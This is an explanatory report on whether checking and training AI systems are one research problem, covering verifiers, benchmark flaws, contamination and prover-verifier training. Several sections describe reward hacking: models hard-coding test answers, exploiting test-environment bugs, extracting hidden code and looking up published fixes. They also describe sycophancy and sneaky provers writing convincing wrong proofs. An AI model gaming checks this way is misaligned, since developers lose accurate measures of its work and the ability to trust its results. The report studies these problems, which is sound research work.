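# Whether checking AI systems and training them are one research problem

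## What checking and training are, and what it would mean for them to be one problem

A check on an AI system is any procedure that evaluates a model or its output. Examples include a suite of tests that runs a program the model wrote, a proof checker, a second model that grades essays, and a staged scenario in which researchers look for dishonesty. Developers use checks to find out what a finished model does. They also use them to build the next model, because a training algorithm can use the same scores to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

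Checking and training increasingly share software. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, says in *Lecture 12* of his course on the subject (2026) that developers are moving towards writing the code for a task once and using it for both training and measurement. Whether checking and training are one research problem depends on what happens to a check once a model has learned from it. It also depends on what "one problem" means, since the phrase covers at least three different claims.

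### How developers train a language model

Training goes in stages, and a judgement of quality enters each stage in a different form.

In pretraining, developers run a neural network through a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They score it only on how much probability it gave the token that actually came next. Developers judge whether the text is true or useful only beforehand, when they choose which documents to include. The resulting model continues text. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (2026), gives the example of a large pretrained model from Meta that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments typical of web pages.

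Fine-tuning on examples keeps the same next-token score but applies it to a much smaller collection of questions with good answers. Whoever wrote or picked those answers decided what counts as good. The model learns to imitate them, and nobody scores the answers it produces itself.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation, and the score it is trained to increase is the *reward*. The RLHF Book illustrates both with a thermostat. The policy decides whether to switch the heater on at a given temperature, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many rounds, settles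 on the choices that earn more reward.

A thermometer supplies the reward for a room, but a language model's reward has to come from a *verifier*, a check that judges a single output. Sometimes the verifier is a program that runs tests on code or compares a final answer with the known one. For tasks with no known answer, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a second model, a reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores the policy's answers in place of the people. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the RLHF in Lambert's title. Both kinds of verifier are checks that run inside the training loop and repeatedly score the model's answers.

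### How developers check a finished model

Most checks on finished models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Scoring may involve comparing the model's answer with a key, running its code, or having another model judge the answer. For longer jobs, the model works in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with the files and tools it needs, and a program or a judge model grades the result. Developers also let users compare two models side by side.

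Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes capability evaluations, which concern what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which concern what it is inclined to do. A model might be able to design a pandemic virus but never do so. Apollo also warns that any behavioural test covers only a small fraction of the inputs a model could receive.

Scores of this kind steer training even when no algorithm optimises them. According to Lambert, developers consult benchmark scores when choosing the mixture of training data, the settings of the training run and which saved version of the model to release, and labs work to raise their scores on about fifty priority evaluations. Researchers outside the labs are under similar pressure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a field in which the justification for a new method largely depends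 on beating the best existing benchmark score. So a check can shape a model through the reward or, more slowly, through a person who uses the same score to choose which version to keep.

Machine learning researchers have long guarded against fooling themselves this way by splitting their data into a training set and a test set. They allow anything on the training set and rank models on the test set. Moritz Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. Frank Rudzicz explains in *M13*, a 2026 course module at Dalhousie University, that a metric is useful only on data the model has never seen. A model that had memorised the answers to its training questions would score perfectly on them and might answer no others correctly.

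Two sets are still too few, because developers try one setting, look at the score, and then try another. They therefore set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set, to guide these choices, and save the test set for the end. Alpesh Nakrani's guide to fine-tuning explains that after twenty decisions based on the validation score, the developer has indirectly fitted the model to it, so it can't serve as the final score. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model that can each answer 70% of questions of some kind, and scores each version on a hundred validation questions, chance alone will typically shift each score by four or five points up or down. If these shifts are independent, the best of the twenty scores will be near 78%, but the version the developer keeps because of that score will still get about 70% on new questions.

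Anyone who adjusts a model after seeing its test score is using the test set as a second validation set, which happens constantly. A lecture in the ML Foundations course (2021) contrasts the ideal procedure, which uses three sets, with the typical one, in which researchers download a public dataset with a fixed split and reuse the same test set. For today's language models, outsiders cannot tell how bad the problem is, because no lab discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it worked to improve on. Test questions also leak into the web pages that developers use for pretraining. Sometimes it is sensible to give up a benchmark as a measure in order to train on its data. Lambert points out that two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, come with high-quality training questions, which a lab has good reason to train on if it does not track those benchmarks.

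### When the check becomes the target

Fresh test questions protect against memorised answers, but they do not help if the scoring rule is inaccurate, and it nearly always is slightly inaccurate. A check usually measures a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the property that developers care about. For example, a user's thumbs-up is a proxy for having helped the user.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Charles Goodhart wrote about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers use them for control. The RLHF Book traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clear example. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that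 the resulting model endorsed nearly anything a user told it, including one user's claim to be a god. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

*Reward hacking* is the blunter form of the problem, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might write the expected test outputs directly into its program instead of computing them.

Over-optimisation differs from memorisation in how the model performs on new questions. An overfitted model does well on its training questions but badly on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimised model has become better at getting high scores from its scorer, so it will also do well on new questions if the scorer stays the same. Lambert calls this a problem of measurement, not generalisation. Typically, the model first improves by the standard developers care about and then gets worse, while the reward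 rises throughout.

To catch over-optimisation, developers need a different scorer as well as different questions. A *held-out check* is one they keep out of training so that its result still carries information about the model. For example, a developer might reward a model for passing one test suite and then judge it with a second suite that wasn't used in training. Researchers at Anthropic split their human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, whose score was true by construction, and tracked that score while training on an imitation of it. If the people who supplied Anthropic's comparisons liked flattery, though, both halves of the data will favour it, and the second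 reward model will miss the fault. A held-out check reveals more when its mistakes differ more from those of the check used as the reward.

Developers can also limit how far the training goes. A *KL penalty* is a term in the training objective that keeps the policy close to the model it started from; it might, for instance, stop a chatbot from drifting into repetitions of some rare word that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective becomes the average, over the answers *y* that the policy gives, of

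$$r(y) - \beta\,\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

where *r*(*y*) is the verifier's score, π(*y*) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The average of the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence "KL". It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have produced. The number β sets the price of drifting.

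Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the policy that maximises this objective. This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model passes a check one time in ten, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The best policy passes about 12% of the time with β at 5, 45% with β at 0.5, and almost always with β at 0.1. The formula includes the verifier's score but not the property the score is meant to measure. If some passing answers are hacks, their probability therefore rises by the same factor as that of genuine solutions, and a larger β, meaning a stronger penalty, limits both increases.

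The penalty is less common than it was. Several recent recipes for models that use tools, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out. Lambert links its decline to the spread of rewards that a program can verify, which he considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

### Three claims inside one

The idea that checking and training are one problem bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

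The weakest sense in which checking and training could be one problem is *shared tools*, meaning that a check built for one can be used for the other. A full run of a modern suite of agent benchmarks can cost more than $100,000, according to a figure Lambert takes from the evaluation specialist Florian Brand. A developer can pay that to check a finished model, but hardly at every step of training. In the other direction, a reward model may be good enough to improve a policy's answers during training and still be a poor guide to how good the final policy is.

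*Shared limits* is the claim that what cannot be checked cannot be trained for, so progress on either checking or training is progress on the other. The "verifier's law" is a similar claim that the ease of training an AI system for a task depends on how easy the task is to verify. Fine-tuning on examples seems to be a counterexample to shared limits, because the model learns from good answers without anyone scoring its own. A defender can reply that somebody had to recognise those answers as good first.

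The reply is harder to defend when the model is more capable than the people who label its data. Ansh, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways to train such a model. Scalable oversight strengthens the overseer, for instance by having one copy of the model argue against another in front of a human judge. Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the overseer weak and relies on the model to learn the right lesson from imperfect labels. If only scalable oversight works, shared limits looks about right, because training then advances as fast as checking does. If a model can reliably learn more than its labels contain, training can advance faster than checking. Ansh thinks researchers should treat the two methods as one research direction and combine them freely. He also suggests training models on hard problems whose answers humans can still judge well, perhaps in cryptography,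 in the hope that the skill carries over to fields where humans can't judge the answers well.

Even then, someone has to find out whether it carried over. Ansh proposes running the experiment in a field where the right answers are known, hiding them from the people doing the training, and comparing the results with them at the end. He concedes that a model with hidden aims could recognise such a field and behave well only there. So a developer might succeed in training for something and have no good way of knowing it.

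The second half of the shared-limits claim also doesn't follow from the first. Even if training for honesty requires some check on honesty, a better check may not improve training, because it might stay better only while no model is trained against it.

*Shared use* is the recommendation that developers use the same check to both evaluate and train the same model. Something like it is implicit in Manning's *Evaluations and alignments for AI*, a textbook chapter that presents evaluation and alignment as a feedback loop in which developers measure behaviour, find the gaps and correct them. The objection is that developers can learn something from a check they hold back that they can no longer learn once it is part of the reward. Someone could therefore fully accept shared tools, agreeing that a test suite would suit either job, and still reject using it for both on the same model. The restriction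 to the same model matters because a check used to reward one model may still be a good measure of another that never trained on it.

How serious the objection is should depend on how exact the check is. The more exact checks include tests for computer code, checkers for formal mathematical proofs, and methods that prove a neural network's output will not change when its input changes slightly. A computer settles each of these by rule, though a test suite can pass a program with a bug that nobody thought to test for. Tests that everyone knows to be imperfect are less exact, followed by lie detectors that work from a model's internal activity, and human or automated readers who look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The most fallible checks are evaluations of alignment itself, where a model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

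## Coding tasks whose tests serve as both exam and reward

Software is a favourable case for treating checking and training as one problem. A programmer writes the tests once, a computer runs them in seconds, and the result works equally well as a score for the model or as a reward in training.

### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a novel diet works would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written tests that cover the task well, anyone can check any solution quickly.

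Wei's "verifier's law" makes the ease of training proportional to the ease of checking. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. For him, a task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible, which Wei calls low noise.
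5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting the first four conditions. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

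He also says that "ability to verify solutions is equivalent to ability to create an RL environment". A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring attempts at them. If he is right, anyone who builds an automatically scored exam has also built an environment for training models.

Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a single open problem, scores them and refines the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Wei points out that overfitting does no harm here, since nobody needs the system to solve any other problem. Training a language model to program is different, because a high score on the training tasks is only a means to doing well on new tasks, many of which have no tests. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, describes the tests in a training set as "privileged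 information" that is often missing when the model is used.

### One package for measuring and training

Prime Intellect's software library *Verifiers* puts Wei's equivalence into practice. Each environment in the library has a dataset of tasks, a harness (the tools and sandbox that the model works with) and a reward function that scores the result. The sample environment in the library's instructions loads the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and its reward function returns 1 if the model's reply equals the stored answer and 0 otherwise. A developer can run a model through an environment to get a score, or use the same environment in the company's training program, which *PRIME-RL* describes as fully decoupled from the construction of environments. Lambert counts more than 2,500 environments on the company's public hub that also serve as evaluations.

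Even this tiny reward function can score answers wrongly. A model that replies "The answer is 42" gets no credit if the stored answer is "42". According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), brittle matching rules reject many valid answers in mathematics training, which deprives the model of training signal.

The following example shows how a mistake in a coding task affects each use. The task asks for a function that counts the days between two dates. The tests call the function on three pairs of dates, and the task description happens to give the same three pairs as examples. The model makes eight attempts and two pass, so the task gives a score of 25% when used as an exam.

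For training, a common algorithm is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which compares attempts at the same task with one another. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses it with eight attempts per task to train a small model on Python problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward *r* and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

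The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The algorithm then makes attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose one of the two passing programs never counts any days, but recognises the three pairs of dates and returns the three expected numbers. The true success rate is then 12.5%, half the measured rate. In training, the hard-coded program gets +1.73, the same as the real solution. A perfect verifier would have given it −0.38 and the real solution +2.65. With the faulty test, training therefore reinforces a program it should discourage, and reinforces the correct one about a third less than it should.

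The damage from a wrong score is easier to repair in the exam than in training. If the developer saved the eight programs, she can read them, spot the cheat and correct the score. Once training has used the wrong score, the model has changed and will probably hard-code answers more often in the next round.

When a verifier's mistakes are random, a single quantity describes the harm in both uses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines the false positive rate ρ⁺ as the chance that the verifier rewards a wrong answer, and the false negative rate ρ⁻ as the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. Subtracting the group average removes whatever reward all answers get regardless of quality, which leaves a training signal scaled by

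$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The exam score also depends on *J*. If a model truly solves a share *p* of the tasks, its expected score is ρ⁺ + *Jp*. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, *J* is 0.7. Two models that truly solve 40% and 60% of the tasks will then score about 38% and 52%. The exam shrinks the difference between them to 0.7 of its real size, and the training signal shrinks by the same factor, so raising *J* improves both. This is about the strongest argument for a shared research problem, but it assumes that the tests' errors are random.

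*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the test results used to train models on code, redrawing the errors each time a task came up again, and then judged the models with the uncorrupted tests. Zhang (2026), summarizing this line of work in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports that training tolerates up to 15% of such noise with little loss. But the errors of a real test suite are not redrawn in this way, because a suite with a gap passes the same wrong program every time.

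### Broken tests in the SWE-bench family

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from real bugs in twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and it must write a change that passes hidden tests. Some tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

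OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One bug report, for example, requested that a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description, such as fixes for three separate bugs when the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

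The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, it was likely to find tests that are too strict and unlikely to find tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that one in July 2026. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task in a separate check, which put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30%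 of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores above 80% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

Some of those broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for this fault in SWE-bench Verified. He asked a model to write changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each passing change and the official repair to compare their behavior. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a change that behaved differently. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. Not all of these differences matter. On an input that the bug report describes,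 Sonnet 5.5's changes behaved differently from the official repair in only 21.8% of tasks. But both attackers faced the same tests, so a test suite's error rate depends partly on which model is trying to pass it, and Wei's fourth condition, low noise, can't be a fixed property of a task.

Tests that are too strict or too lenient affect exams and training differently. A strict test lowers the exam score, so a lab that trusts the score will underestimate what its model can do. In training, such a test often has no effect, because if all eight attempts at a task fail, they earn the same reward, every normalised reward is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The test does more harm if one attempt happens to use the name it requires. Training then reinforces that attempt over seven others that may be just as good, so the model learns to guess or remember what the project's maintainers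 wrote. A lenient test raises the exam score and, in training, rewards incomplete work.

Programs that pass their tests without correctly fixing the bug have already entered training data. Rajan examined programs that developers had kept because they passed their tests and then used to fine-tune an open coding agent. He ran 873 of them alongside the official repairs, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A model that reviewed these differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong repairs. One of these checked for the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a prepared table. No person labelled any of the cases, and the estimate of wrong repairs ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews them.

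Zhang's experiment suggests that a weak test suite can be a poor measure of a coding model's performance and still be almost as good a training reward as a strong one. He trained a small model on 250 short Python exercises, once with the original tests (about three per exercise) and once with a much larger set that another project had generated (about 105 per exercise). Everything else was the same, and he judged both versions on held-out exercises with the larger set. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and in a detailed audit nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Yet the model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other.

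Zhang found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the gaps. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. This may be because a bug that slips past three tests in one exercise doesn't help in the next. Looking up the expected answers, by contrast, works on any task where the model can access them, so rewarding it could do far more harm. Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which systematic errors of this type led to anything from a plateau to a collapse. He limits his own claim to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps.

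Even an honest pass on a fair test can overstate what the model has done. METR (2025), an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, reviewed code from an AI agent that passed all the human-written tests. Its reviewers' rough estimate was that a programmer would still need 26 minutes on average to make the code fit to merge, about a third of the time the original job had taken.

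### Cheating during the exam

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR used more than 100 coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that these tasks take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

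METR usually counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the longest and most informative tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these measurements robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

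None of the three rules can be right for every attempt, because a model that cheats may or may not have been able to do the task honestly. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own coding models, had a model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had found the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor cut off access to the project's history and most of the internet, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so Opus evidently could solve many of the problems whose answers it had looked up.

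The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, so the unrestricted exam had been adequate for that model but was misleading for a later one. Cursor's results warrant some caution because the company has a private benchmark to promote. But it also reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the study's largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

METR did not trace Sol's cheating to any part of its training. Reinforcement learning on tests could encourage such cheating, as the example with the dates shows, and developers at the AI company Poolside saw something similar during a training run. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) recount in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that their model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over one weekend to about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, which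 made the developers suspicious. The model had been finding the official fixes in files that the benchmark's makers had left in the task environment.

The team closed that gap, then found the model searching the web for answers instead. Blocking the web would make many tasks impossible, and searching for information is part of a programmer's job. Adams and colleagues conclude that a pass rate is no longer enough and that developers also have to look at how a model got its result. They are building judge models to do this, but these catch only the tricks the team already knows.

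### Contamination and practice on the format

A model may also have seen a benchmark's answers during training. This problem, called *contamination*, was the other reason OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models over up to 15 turns and find out how much of the benchmark they had memorized. All three could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Contamination can also help a model pass overly strict tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the description left out and that someone new to the project would have had to guess. The model seemed to have learned about it from the software's release notes.

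Developers try to remove overlap between training and test tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 evaluation items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Searching only for identical text would miss paraphrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists other routes to contamination, including training and test items that come from a common source and held-out sets that a developer reuses too often. Developers can also catch memorisation by rewriting known problems with new numbers and checking whether the model still solves them, as Lambert describes.

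Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen models with random rewards, which contained no information about mathematics, and the models' mathematics scores still went up. Lambert thinks only contamination of the original models can explain this. Zhang attributes it to a bias in how GRPO limits the size of its updates.

Practice on a test's format is harder to object to, because the model sees none of the test's questions. But a model that has practiced on thousands of similar multiple-choice questions may still beat an equally able one that has not. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called "train-before-test", in which the evaluator gives every model practice on the task before comparing them. Suitable practice material is not always available. For example, the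 official training questions for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, mostly concern reading comprehension. The paper therefore proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set. This method makes training part of the measurement, which connects the two more closely than shared code does.

The usual response to contamination is to write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this and points to its GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. It admits that this takes a lot of resources. Jain also prefers private code, because a model can't remember or look up a fix that nobody has published.

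Fresh private tasks make scores meaningful again when models have been passing by remembering or looking up answers, at least until someone trains on the new tasks or consults them too often. They don't fix a weak grader, because a model that can read the hidden tests during the exam can do so on a new task too. Graders are sometimes sound, however. Rajan had an AI agent attack the graders of 61 scientific computing tasks in the Terminal-Bench-Science benchmark, and it could not cheat its way past any of them.

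### How much the shared code settles

The same environment can serve as an exam or as training because answers are scored the same way however the scores are used. That is good evidence that the two can share tools. But the value of an exam also depends on whether the model has trained on its tasks, and developers control that by choosing which tasks to hold back. *EnvHarness* (2026) trained on 100 tasks from one subset of SWE-bench and evaluated on 407 from another, excluding any that appeared in both. Training and evaluation therefore shared scoring code but no tasks. However, both subsets draw on the same twelve projects, so the model may still have practised on code that came up in the exam.

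Exams and training also need somewhat different tasks. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task that all eight attempts fail, but an exam can usefully include tasks that no current model solves, because they leave room to measure progress. People can also read the attempts in an exam, which would be far too slow for the many thousands in a training run.

The case for a shared research problem is stronger for test repair. A test that catches a wrong program improves both the exam and the reward, although Zhang's small models gained little from the better reward. Repairing tests is difficult. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block known cheats, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the official fix. SWE-bench Pro's developers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacker still found wrong changes that passed the tests in 23 of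 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

Better training makes this work more urgent, because stronger models find gaps that weaker ones miss. Stronger models are also better tools for finding and fixing those gaps. Rajan describes a project in which one model attacks a benchmark's graders while another repairs them. The project reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on the Terminal-Bench coding benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

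## Mathematical provers and verifiers trained together

A test suite for code is usually a fixed program that people write and later repair. In mathematics, developers can use one run of reinforcement learning to improve the verifier and another to improve the model it scores. This is the strongest case for treating checking and training as one research problem, because training is what makes the verifier better.

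Mathematics needs trained checkers because checking final answers is not enough. A model can reach the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. One solution is to have the model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts only valid steps. This is a *sound check*, meaning it never passes anything that lacks the property it tests for. But most mathematics is written in ordinary language, and experts read it too slowly to score every attempt in a training run.

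### Provers that have to convince a smaller model

OpenAI ran an early version of joint training on grade-school word problems with known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted solutions that people could check easily, a property they call legibility. They first trained a model only to get the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than with the untrained model's solutions.

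The game adds a verifier, a much smaller model that reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the sneaky prover it earns reward for incorrect ones that do. Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. The verifier learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
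2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover against it in both roles. In their main runs they stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones.

The sneaky prover's successes then become training examples for the next verifier. Ideally, this leads to two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold at an equilibrium of an idealised game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real neural networks have no such guarantee, so the researchers also trained new attackers to see how long each verifier would keep rejecting their wrong solutions.

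Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. After the first round, no attacker fooled a verifier one hundredth the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, but some could still fool a verifier one thousandth the prover's size until the fifth round. The helpful prover became more accurate, and by the end contractors could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's. It remained less accurate than the model trained only on final answers, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. They suspect that developers could reduce this gap by letting one model solve the problem in its own way and training another to write up the solution.

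The gains for human readers depended on how the researchers rewarded the prover. In one variant, they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier still became harder to exploit, but contractors showed no significant improvement in judging the solutions. In the main version, contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. Both results for contractors come from pilot studies with design flaws. If the second result holds, the method that makes good solutions easier to check also produces a model skilled at writing bad ones that people accept.

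### A grader for proofs and a grader for its criticisms

By late 2025, developers were applying joint training to olympiad proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and grade them without a reference solution.

The team trained the grader first. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. The grader learned to list the problems in a proof and then give a score *s*′. If it used the required format, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score.

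This reward left a loophole, because a grader could correctly give a bad proof 0 for a false reason, such as by rejecting a valid step and missing the actual error. Mathematicians therefore scored the grader's criticisms too, and the team trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the proof's score. The team multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict with a baseless criticism could receive no reward.

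On held-out proofs, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these quality figures, so part of the increase may reflect skill at getting high scores from the meta-verifier.

The team then used the grader to train a proof writer. When they asked the writer to assess its own proof in the same reply, it tended to claim success even where the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment. For a reply in the right format, the total is

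$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where *s* is now the grader's score for the proof, *s*′ is the writer's own score for it, and *m* is the meta-verification score for the written self-assessment. A writer that submits a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0, but one that explains accurately why the proof fails earns 0.24. For a proof worth 0.5, an accurate assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of full marks earns at most 0.50. A correct proof that the writer recognises as correct earns 1. The most profitable strategy is therefore to find and fix as many errors as possible before submitting.

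The formula rewards agreement with the grader, which is the same as honesty only when the grader is right. If the grader gives a flawed proof full marks, a writer that also calls it perfect can earn a reward of 1, while one that reports the fatal flaw and scores the proof 0 earns only 0.76.

### Turning extra checking into training data

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and mathematicians needed longer to find them. DeepSeek replaced the mathematicians' labels with repeated checking by the models. The grader writes many independent criticisms of each new proof, and each criticism that reports a problem is meta-verified several times. A criticism counts as valid if a majority of those checks confirm it. If enough of the criticisms that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear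 cases or sends them to experts.

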